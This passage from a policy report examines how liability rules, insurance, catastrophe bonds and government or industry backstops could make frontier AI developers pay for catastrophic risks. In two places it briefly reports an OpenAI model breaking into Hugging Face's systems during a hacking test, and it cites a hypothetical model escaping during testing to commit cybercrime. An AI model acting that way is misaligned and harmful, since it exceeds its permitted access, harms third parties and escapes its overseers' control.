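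The defence fails once the award exceeds the developer's assets. If the filter reduced the chance of the accident to 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $1 trillion to keep the developer's expected payment at $1 billion. A developer with $240 billion would expect to pay only $240 million, although the disaster would be just as likely as before. The developers with the least money would gain the most from hiding the problem.

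The court would also have to use the developer's own accident rate. *Deterrence and Damages*, a law article about the ordinary multiplier, distinguishes multipliers based on each defendant's chance of punishment from those based on the average for all defendants. If the court used an industry average accident rate of 1 in 10, the award would stay at $10 billion even if the developer halved its own rate. The developer would save $500 million in expected punitive damages without making a disaster any less likely.

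Trout also argues that accidents that share a cause with a catastrophe might be hard to identify, and that the threat of punitive damages would be a very indirect way of telling developers what to fix. Developers might decide that lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. In the worked example, legal work that halved the expected award would save $500 million, as much as safety work that halved the risk of disaster. Trout would prefer a government insurer that charged developers for the risk in advance.

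### Has anyone adopted it?

As of December 2026, no court or legislature appears to have adopted near-miss damages. Weil was still presenting them as a proposal at Harvard College (2026) in February. Weil has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York, but Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* describes them as strict liability bills. They would make a developer pay if its AI system did something that would be a tort if a person did it and that neither the user nor any intermediary intended or could reasonably have anticipated.

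Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to make such a large change by themselves. Legislatures can change state tort law, but when they do, they almost always make it harder to sue. Weil's main hope is that making developers pay for the risks they create will look moderate if politicians start to consider banning or pausing the most advanced AI.

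## Will private insurers cover the risk and make developers safer?

Shavell's case for compulsory insurance assumes that insurers will sell the cover, can pay the claims, and can tell how careful their clients are, and Weil's insurance rule for AI needs the same. Whether insurers will pay is separate from whether they will make developers safer, because an insurer could pay every claim and still leave its clients more careless than before. In 2026 many American insurers have been moving away from AI risk, and those that cover it offer far too little to pay for a catastrophe. Insurers have a better chance of making developers more careful than of paying for a catastrophe, but probably only through a kind of insurer that AI companies do not yet have.

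### The new exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance covered AI losses like any others, because standard policies did not mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). The name recalls "silent cyber", the hacking losses that insurers discovered about twenty years ago in policies that had not been priced to cover them.

Verisk's Insurance Services Office drafts the forms that most American liability insurers base their policies on. In January 2026, Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to policies for products and completed work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as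 Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers with approval don't have to use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. But a lawyer who follows the filings told Jergler that insurers would probably start using the exclusions soon.

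Some of the wording is very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under such a clause, tracing a harm to AI could make it harder for the victim to collect compensation. If a patient sues a small clinic over a wrong diagnosis and blames the clinic's AI system, the insurer can refuse to pay, and the clinic may have little money of its own.

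Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models, during a test of the model's hacking ability, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Security executives have since urged companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover what a rogue agent does.

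For now, insurers cover a good deal of AI risk unintentionally. In July the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, published a report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mentioned the agents nor charged for covering them. American courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy is ambiguous. This may help today's victims, but it gives insurers a reason to adopt the exclusions.

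### Cover for businesses that use AI

A few specialist insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI, mostly to businesses that use it. Munich Re pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla AI covers mistakes such as invented facts, up to $25 million per client, and AIUC's limit is $50 million.

Users need this cover because their contracts with developers leave them with most of the risk. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit the company's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A business that paid OpenAI $200,000 in that period and lost $5 million because of a faulty agent could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. An insurer that paid the business's claim and then sued OpenAI in its place would usually face the same limit. The main exception is copyright and other intellectual property, where the big developers promise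 to cover claims against their customers.

Victims who never signed such a contract can still sue the developer for their full loss, but a policy that a user buys doesn't increase the developer's ability to pay. It could also reduce the pressure on the developer if users' insurers cover the losses from ordinary failures and can recover little of that money from the developer.

### Cover for developers

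According to Trout, insurance brokers in December 2025 generally expected developers' existing policies to pay for the kinds of harm AI had caused so far, such as false statements and copyright infringement. For example, an "errors and omissions" policy might pay if a careless developer's AI agent put a bug in a customer's software, and a general liability policy might pay if an AI system in a physical product injured someone.

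The same policies would be of little use after a catastrophe. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they might pay nothing if an AI agent shut down a power grid. They also limit what the insurer pays for each mistake. If one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, a policy with a limit of $5 million per claim pays $5 million in total, not $250 million.

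The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, but a person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Even $300 million would pay for only 30% of a $1 billion accident and 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster.

Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has given indemnities with no upper limit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Both facts come from that filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October.

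Anthropic also warns in its S-1 that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as reported in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). One insurer or even the whole industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

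Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence by itself. But Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, has also said that the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that build the models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a *captive*, a subsidiary that a company sets up and funds to cover its own losses. A captive can ensure that some money is available when a claim arrives. But a developer that puts $1 billion into a captive has $1 billion less elsewhere, so the total it can pay doesn't increase unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers.

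### Why the losses are hard to price

Insurers can handle large losses that don't all arrive at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI mistake. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the mistakes are independent, the total will stay below $130 million in more than 99% of years, so a fair premium is a little over $10,000 per business.

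Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a defect that hits every one of them. The insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the bad one. It must have the $10 billion ready. If its investors wanted an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each business's premium would rise to more than $80,000. Many businesses would not pay eight times their expected loss, and many insurers do not have $10 billion to commit.

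Even if developers' accidents were independent, an insurer would have a similar problem because there are so few frontier developers. With five clients, it could not count on premiums from those without accidents to cover the claims of the others.

The lack of past disasters makes it hard even to estimate the average loss. If an insurer relied only on the historical record, and the risk stayed constant, it would need about 300 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one was below 1%. If it pooled the records of five developers, it would still need 60 years. For a $1 billion policy, a 1% chance implies a fair premium of $10 million and a 0.1% chance implies $1 million, so the insurer could easily charge ten times too much or too little.

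Insurers can learn little about the size of a typical loss from the claims so far. CSIS lists AI-related losses ranging from about 800 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The danger also changes quickly. According to an analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Insurers also can't examine a model such as Anthropic's Mythos, which only selected organisations may use.

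The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, checked generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three outright, including those for the largest possible loss and for how much the insurer can find out about its clients.

Insurers can still price some harms that have not happened yet. They use physical models to estimate hurricane damage and network models to estimate how a cyberattack might spread. Trout's case studies of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism suggest that insurers can generally price a danger they know about, even with little data, but struggle with dangers nobody has thought of. If so, an insurer might put a reasonable price on the risk of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, but probably not on whatever a much more capable model might do in two years.

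### How an insurer can make its clients careful

Any insurer first has to overcome moral hazard. Suppose a developer rich enough to pay for a $10 billion accident could halve the yearly chance of one, from 1% to 0.5%, by spending $20 million on safety. Without insurance, it would spend the money because doing so would reduce its expected damages by $50 million a year. If an insurer covered all the damages at a fixed premium, the developer would no longer save anything by making an accident less likely.

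Insurers have several ways to restore the incentive. They can make the developer pay the first part of any loss, called a *deductible*. A $2 billion deductible would make the safety work worth $10 million a year to the developer, which is still less than the work costs. But if the insurer could check that the developer had done the work, it could also cut the premium by the $40 million it expects to save. The developer would then save the full $50 million, as it would without insurance.

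An insurer can also inspect its clients, require precautions, refuse to cover reckless companies, and deny a claim if the client broke the policy's terms. Insurers sometimes also fund safety research, because they save money on every client that uses the results. In 1896, American fire insurers founded the association that still writes fire codes, and since 1959 car insurers have funded the institute that publishes well-known crash-test ratings.

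In the $10 billion example, even a perfect insurer only restores the care the developer would have taken without insurance. Insurance makes a developer safer only if something else was already making it careless. The best-known cause is inability to pay, and a developer in that position will rarely buy enough cover unless the law requires it. Trout therefore judges insurance by first identifying what is distorting a company's decisions, then asking whether an insurer could correct it without creating more moral hazard than it removes.

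### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, the closest precedent, did little to make clients safer, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). One reason was that insurers lacked data. American companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so they usually didn't disclose those. Attackers also changed their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

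Insurers also struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most premiums depended on the client's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less. Insurers would have learned more from inspections, but clients disliked them and could switch to a less demanding insurer. As EconoFact notes, assessing these risks can require intrusive access to a company's systems.

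The lawyers whom insurers supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording or sharing what had gone wrong, because plaintiffs might have used the information in court. This protected the client from liability but kept insurers from learning which safeguards worked.

An AI insurer would face the same temptation. Its expected payment depends on the chance of an accident, p, and the chance that a victim can trace the harm and prove the case, q. Halving q saves the insurer as much as halving p, and legal defence may cost less than a safety programme. Insurance could therefore make AI harms harder to trace.

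Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI. Companies can legally leave many AI incidents unreported, few insurers employ people who can examine a frontier model, and experts disagree about which safeguards work best. They make an exception for frequent, easily seen harms, such as self-driving car crashes. For other harms, they prefer laws like California's SB 53, because its incident reports would supply some of the data insurers lack.

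CSIS accepts much of this history but is more hopeful. It argues that cyber insurance failed because insurers lacked reliable inspections and shared incident records, and that governments could supply both for AI. Its report recommends a national incident database and licensed independent organisations to check companies' safety practices. Schwarcz and Wolff also want mandatory reporting, but they still disagree with CSIS about how much insurers would do with the information.

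The Texas oil and gas bonds show that insurers can sometimes discipline a dangerous industry. But a frontier developer's attempts to keep a model from deceiving its users are much harder to judge than a driller's record of plugging its wells.

### The case for a specialised insurer

Trout thinks insurance could do more good in frontier AI than it did in cybersecurity, if a law created the right kind of insurer. Trout's employer, AIUC, could gain if governments relied more on insurance. But AIUC did not fund the study, and the mandate Trout proposes would cover catastrophes far larger than AIUC's $50 million limit.

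According to this argument, a developer might neglect rare disasters for several reasons. A company racing for market share gains little from safety research that its rivals can copy. The founder most eager to release a powerful model may be the one who most underestimates its dangers. A careless company could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, while suffering only part of the harm. Insurers are usually more cautious, and a yearly premium makes the developer pay now for a distant risk.

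Trout expects insurance to help most with accidents that hurt people who are not the developer's customers. Even without liability, a developer has a reason to avoid harming its customers, because they can leave. One of Trout's examples was a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. A milder version happened seven months later, when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI covering the damage.

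Trout would therefore require insurance only for catastrophes, and would encourage developers to buy it from one specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual* (an insurer owned by its policyholders). A developer could not satisfy the rule with a captive insurer that covered nobody else, because no outsider would then have a reason to inspect the developer. Trout thinks a broad mandate with low coverage limits and few restrictions would work less well. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance, modelled on that for nuclear power.

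This plan avoids some of the failures that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. An insurer with five very large clients can send engineers to each one, which a cyber insurer with thousands of small clients can't do. With only one insurer, no developer could escape an inspection by switching insurers. The insurer would also keep more of the benefit from any safety research it paid for. Trout adds that strict liability would give lawyers less to argue about, although they could still dispute which model caused the harm.

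A mutual would also give developers a reason to watch one another. If one of five members caused a $20 billion loss and all five shared it equally, the other four would pay $16 billion. To prevent such losses, members could elect a board that imposed strict inspections. But the careless member would pay only $4 billion, so its incentive to be careful would be weak unless the mutual charged it more. Members might also vote for lax standards that suited them all, or for tests that delayed a rival's next model.

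Nuclear power offers some support for mutuals. Trout suggests that the industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has done more for safety than American Nuclear Insurers, which belongs to a group of insurance companies. The comparison is not quite fair. The mutual mainly covers damage to its members' own plants, which they already have good reason to prevent, while American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public. Trout also concedes that nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without these insurers.

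If insurance were mandatory, the insurer's power to refuse cover would probably matter more than its prices. A fair premium for a $20 billion policy, roughly the most commercial insurers could provide, would be $200 million a year if the yearly chance of a full claim were 1%. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Halving the risk would save the company $100 million a year, or roughly half a day's revenue. But if the law barred Anthropic from releasing a model without cover, a refusal could cost it billions. The insurer would in effect be a private licensing agency and, like a regulator, would need to know which models were safe enough.

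The insurer's own loss would also stop at the policy limit. With a $20 billion limit, it would pay the same after a $20 billion accident as after a $1 trillion disaster. Containment that reduced a possible disaster from $1 trillion to $50 billion would save the insurer nothing, so the insurer would have no financial reason to require it. Trout expects precautions against insurable catastrophes to reduce larger ones as well. This is plausible for precautions that make accidents of every size less likely, but less so for those that only keep a bad accident from becoming worse.

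### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers lack. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that developers issue *catastrophe bonds*, which insurers already use to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI bond would work as follows:

1. The developer sets up a separate legal company to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the company holds their money in safe assets.
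3. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a *coupon*, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined catastrophe (the *trigger*) occurs, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the harm, and the investors lose it.
5. If no catastrophe occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

Because the money is already in a separate company, victims could receive that part of their compensation even if the developer failed, and they would not have to compete with its suppliers for it. Investors can also spread their money over many unrelated risks, so a loss that would cripple an insurer might cost each of them little.

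The coupon has to exceed the expected loss, or nobody would buy the bond. The coupon is L + mL, where L is the share of their money that investors expect to lose each year and m is the multiple of L they demand for taking the risk. Reti and Weil assume that L is 2% and m is between 4 and 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

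Even $5 billion is only 0.5% of a $1 trillion disaster. The cover is also expensive, since at a 10% coupon developers would pay $50 million a year for bonds expected to pay out $10 million. A small lab might find this worthwhile, but Anthropic could pay a $500 million claim from its cash, so it would have little reason to buy the cover voluntarily. Reti and Weil suggest regulators could require it.

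The bonds are also meant to make developers safer. An independent index would rate each developer's safety practices, and a developer with a worse rating would pay a higher coupon. Suppose a careful developer paid 10% and a careless one 14%. On $100 million of cover, the careless one would pay an extra $4 million a year, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. On $1 billion of cover, the difference would be $40 million a year, enough to pay for some safety work but not to make up for delaying an important model.

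The bonds' prices might also reveal what investors think of the danger. They would be hard to interpret, because a 12% coupon could mean an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 5, or an expected loss of 3% and a multiple of 3. An AI disaster would probably also send technology shares down, so investors might demand a high coupon even if they thought a disaster unlikely. Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers assume. The lack of buyers might also mean that investors dislike risks they cannot measure.

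The trigger for payment determines whether the bonds avoid the problem of tracing harm. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a certain speed, without anyone having to prove who caused the damage. Reti and Weil discuss three possible triggers for AI.

| Trigger | What someone must establish | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | The developer's model caused the harm, and the developer is liable | Victims and investors may wait years |
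| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set level | The event happened, and it involved a model the bond covers | The event may not match the harm |
| AI-related losses across the industry pass a set total | AI caused the losses, but not whose AI | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

A court trigger requires as much proof as an ordinary lawsuit, so it solves only the problem of payment. With an event trigger, nobody has to show that the developer was careless or that the attack would have failed without the model. But if the bond covers only one developer, someone still has to identify the model, which could be impossible if an attacker ran a modified copy on a private computer. The industry-wide trigger requires the least proof, but investigators must still find out that AI was involved. After a blackout caused by malicious code of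 unknown origin, a bond with any of these triggers might fail to pay out.

Reti and Weil also suggest combining triggers. The money could go into a protected account as soon as a specified technical failure occurred, and victims would receive it once a court found the developer liable. This would keep the money available during a long lawsuit, but victims would still have to win the case.

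## What could a public or industry-wide backstop do?

Commercial insurers and catastrophe bonds might together supply $25 billion after an AI disaster. Once that and the developer's own money ran out, any further compensation would have to come from other developers or the government. A *backstop* is money that the state or a whole industry provides when a company and its insurers cannot pay. Most proposals for an AI backstop borrow from the one American nuclear power has had since 1957. A backstop can get far more money to victims, but many designs give the developer no extra reason to prevent the disaster, and some weaken its incentive to do so.

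### The nuclear scheme

In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because nobody knew how much they might owe after an accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which aimed to guarantee money for victims and to limit what the industry could owe, according to the Department of Energy (2021).

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the scheme works today. Each plant must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If damage from an accident exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to $158 million per reactor. The owners pay these *retrospective premiums* only after an accident. A 5% surcharge can add about $7.9 million per reactor. The insurance, premiums and surcharge total about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress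 must then decide whether to provide more money, but the Act does not specify a source for it.

Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor does $50 billion of damage to the public.

| Source of money | Who pays | Amount | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's insurance | A pool of insurance companies | $0.5 billion | $49.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $34.5 billion |
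| 5% surcharge | The same owners | $0.8 billion | $33.7 billion |
| Beyond the cap | Whoever Congress chooses, if it acts | Up to $33.7 billion | Depends on Congress |

The victims would also have to wait. An owner owes at most $24.7 million per reactor in retrospective premiums in any year, so the $15 billion could take more than six years to arrive.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US government promised $500 million for nuclear accidents on top of $60 million of private insurance. For large reactors, payments from the industry have since replaced that promise, though several AI proposals still describe the government as the scheme's top layer.

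No American nuclear accident has used up a plant's own insurance. The costliest was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says insurance was available by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Insurers advanced them living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

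### One company answers for everyone

Suppose a reactor melts down because a supplier's valve sticks and a contractor ignores an alarm. Under ordinary tort law, a court might have to divide the blame among the supplier, the contractor and the reactor's operator. Under Price-Anderson, the operator takes on all liability to the public, whoever made the mistake. This is called *exclusive liability*. In many countries victims can sue only the operator. American victims can also sue the supplier, but the operator's cover pays. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences.

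Exclusive liability settles who in the supply chain must pay, but victims still have to prove that the accident hurt them. About 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on Three Mile Island. In 1996 a federal judge rejected their test cases for lack of evidence that enough radiation had reached the plaintiffs to cause their illnesses.

If developers bore exclusive liability for AI disasters, victims would no longer have to work out the roles of the developer, the company that fine-tuned the model and the company that deployed it. They would still need to know which developer's model was involved, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. Nuclear meltdowns don't raise this problem because it is obvious which reactor melted down.

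### What a cap does to care

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of this scheme for AI. Frontier developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. They would have to insure this liability, so they would pay premiums every year and their insurers would pay victims after a disaster.

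Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap an unjustified subsidy. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, replies that the right to sue is not a right to collect, because a defendant can run out of money. Who is right depends on how the cap compares with the company's assets. If K is the most that the law can make a developer pay, the share of the harm it expects to bear becomes:

q × min(h, A, K) / h

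A liability cap has no effect if it exceeds the developer's assets (A), because bankruptcy already limits what the developer pays. Setting the cap below A subsidizes the developer by reducing that amount. If courts are certain to trace a $1 trillion harm to Anthropic, a $200 billion cap would reduce the share of the harm it pays for from 24% to 20%, and a $20 billion cap would reduce it to 2%.

Trout recommends setting the cap well above what developers can pay. In 2024, Trout doubted that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful. Anthropic and Alphabet could now each pay more than that, so by Trout's standard the cap should be higher. But commercial insurers could cover only about $20 billion.

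The nuclear cap is clearly a subsidy for large utilities. In the $50 billion accident, the owner of the failed reactor would pay about $166 million in premiums and surcharge, or 0.3% of the damage, and so would the owner of a perfectly run reactor a thousand miles away. Nuclear operators have other strong reasons to be careful, since an accident can destroy a plant worth billions and the government can withdraw their licences. Frontier developers have no comparable licence that a government could withdraw.

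### A federal layer on top

Gregory Allen's CSIS report recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop for AI but hold it in reserve. Private insurance or the companies' own money would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund the next tens of billions, and the government the rest. The figures come from AIUC's July report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) similarly combines compulsory insurance with an industry pool and federal reinsurance.

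The AIUC report also describes a severe AI event with about $100 billion in direct losses. With a $20 billion industry fund, taxpayers would pay $79.5 billion of that (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

As private insurers withdraw, this backstop is mainly meant to keep insurance available to businesses that use AI. Governments have done the same for terrorism insurance. Britain created a reinsurance pool in 1993 after IRA bombings in London, and the United States created a federal programme after the September 11 attacks. The American programme charges insurers nothing in advance and pays 80% of their losses above a deductible. CSIS prefers the nuclear model because the AIUC report warns that the terrorism programme works as a subsidy and may have encouraged moral hazard.

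CSIS proposes building its incident database before Congress launches the backstop, because otherwise nobody would know how large each layer should be. If private insurers proved able to cover AI losses, the federal layer would never pay anything. But if Congress waits and the first large loss is a catastrophe, it will have to improvise a response.

The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and CSIS wants the law to specify the kind of model failure, the minimum loss and the official who decides whether an event qualifies. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, for example, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a policy exclusion for war applied. They settled the $1.4 billion dispute in 2024. Similarly, in nuclear law, the rule that strips reactor owners of their defences applies only to an "extraordinary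 nuclear occurrence", and regulators decided that Three Mile Island was not one.

CSIS also points out that Price-Anderson covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas a faulty model could harm thousands of businesses. An AI scheme would need a new way to certify disasters and to decide how much of each loss developers and deployers should bear themselves.

### The state as a paid insurer

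In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government charge developers in advance for the risk of disasters too large for any insurer. A developer would have to pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the government would cover the developer's liability if a disaster followed.

For the earlier example of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1 billion, the same as the punitive damages the developer would expect to pay under Weil's formula. But the fee is due in advance, so a developer that halved the risk would save $500 million immediately, if the government recognised the improvement. The fee doesn't depend on whether anyone could later trace a disaster to the developer or whether the developer could pay for it. It could even cover human extinction, after which no one could pay damages.

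The fee is in effect a tax on risk, as Trout acknowledges, so someone has to estimate the risk. Trout would survey independent experts and the developers, using a method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Answers that are more common than respondents predicted earn a larger reward. If respondents expected 20% of the group to put the risk above 1 in 10,000 and 35% did, that answer would score well. The method rewards honesty as long as respondents expect most others to be honest. To stop a developer from understating its own risk, the government could exclude that developer's answers when setting the developer's fee.

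This could bring out what experts privately believe, but it cannot show that they are right, because it rewards surprisingly common answers rather than true ones. There is some evidence that people can price rare disasters. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that early nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once every 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right. A government study had estimated once every 20,000 years. But those insurers were judging many similar reactors, whereas each new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier one had.

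The fee must also depend on how careful each developer is. The government used to charge nuclear plants for its cover based on their maximum power output. Trout criticises this because it gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the effective computing power of a training run, which could have the same flaw. Two developers that used equal computing power would pay the same even if one had done far more safety work, unless the survey also assessed them individually.

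Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research through *quadratic funding*, which favours projects that several developers support. A project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $25 million, of which the government would pay $20 million. If a single developer gave $5 million, the government would add nothing. The subsidy gives developers a reason to fund research that helps all of them.

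### Making developers pay for each other

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other frontier developers cover whatever the developer at fault could not pay. State funds that pay the customers of failed insurance companies work in a similar way. Unlike ordinary joint and several liability, the rule would apply to companies that had no part in the accident.

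Normally, the other companies would pay only after the developer at fault had paid all it could. Riskier companies would owe larger shares, based on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman would consider making the other companies pay sooner if bankruptcy might interrupt important safety work or let a less responsible company buy the developer's assets. The developer might then have to repay its rivals over time.

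Suppose OpenAI caused a $1 trillion disaster and paid its $100 billion in cash. If Alphabet and Anthropic were the only other members, they could add $415 billion and $240 billion, for a total of $755 billion, but all three companies would then have nothing left. The rule works best for harms that exceed one developer's assets but not the group's. For a $200 billion disaster, OpenAI would pay half and the other two could pay the rest.

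The table uses the earlier example of a developer that has $100 billion and could halve the 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by spending $0.6 billion a year on safety. In this example, courts always trace the harm to the developer. Under the layered scheme, the developer pays the first $0.5 billion of damages and $4 billion of a $20 billion industry fund, and the law shields it from further claims. For simplicity, the state insurer charges its fee every year.

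| Arrangement | Most that victims could receive | Developer's loss in a disaster | What the safety work saves it each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $100 billion | $100 billion | $0.5 billion: declines |
| Layers with a cap | $1 trillion | $4.5 billion | $0.02 billion: declines |
| Shared residual liability | $755 billion | $100 billion | $0.5 billion: declines, unless rivals pay or insist |
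| State insurer, fee based on actual risk | $1 trillion | Nothing beyond its fees | $5 billion: does the work |
| State insurer, fee based on computing power | $1 trillion | Nothing beyond its fees | Nothing: declines |

Victims receive ten times as much under the layered scheme as they would with no backstop, but the scheme almost eliminates the developer's financial reason to do the safety work. Congress could avoid this by leaving out the cap and letting the government recover its payments from the developer. The developer would then have as much to lose as it does now.

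If courts had only a 30% chance of tracing the harm to the developer, the savings in the first three rows would fall by 70%, but the risk-based fee would still save the developer $5 billion. Friedman accepts that shared liability loses its force if courts rarely hold any developer liable.

### Fukushima

Japan had exclusive liability without a cap. Its law made nuclear operators pay for all the damage from an accident, even if they had been careful, but required only about $1.5 billion of cover per plant. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Damages have since exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

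TEPCO could not pay, but the government kept it from failing. Within five months of the accident, parliament created a fund that gave TEPCO government money to compensate victims. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators would repay the money over decades. In 2012 the state took a controlling stake in TEPCO in return for ¥1 trillion, then worth about $12.5 billion. The victims received far more than they could have collected from a bankrupt company. Under Price-Anderson, the U.S. industry would have owed at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident with three reactors, and Congress would have had to decide what to do about any damage above that amount.

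Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 its own analysis suggested that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, but by 2011 the company had not built defences against one. Tohoku Electric, another utility with unlimited liability, had built its Onagawa plant on higher ground, and that plant shut down safely even though it was closer to the epicentre. The liability rule evidently left much to each company's judgment.

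TEPCO's shareholders still lost about 90% of the value of their shares. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025.

### Expecting a rescue

A company that expects the government to rescue it has less to lose from a disaster, though nobody has shown that TEPCO neglected the tsunami risk for this reason. A developer with $150 billion would save $0.75 billion a year from the safety work, so it would spend the $0.6 billion that the work costs. If it thought there was a 50% chance that the government would protect its assets after a disaster, the work would save it only $0.375 billion a year, and it would not pay for it.

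Trout suggests that the major developers may already be counting on a government rescue. A government can say that it won't rescue a developer, but it may change its mind if hospitals and banks depend on the developer's models, or if letting the developer fail would mean falling behind China.

Trout favours an explicit backstop because it lets the government set conditions before a rescue is needed. The government could charge fees, require inspections or make shareholders lose everything before taxpayers pay. It could also compensate victims directly, without helping the developer, and then pursue their claims itself. These terms would improve on an unspoken promise of rescue if the government enforced them during a crisis.

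### Can rivals keep each other safe?

Friedman's main hope for deterrence is that developers would watch one another. In the table, the safety work is worth only $0.5 billion to the developer but would save its two rivals about $3.3 billion a year in expected payments. Either rival would gain by paying for the work itself. Friedman expects companies in this position to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and form a mutual insurer, as many large competing law firms have done.

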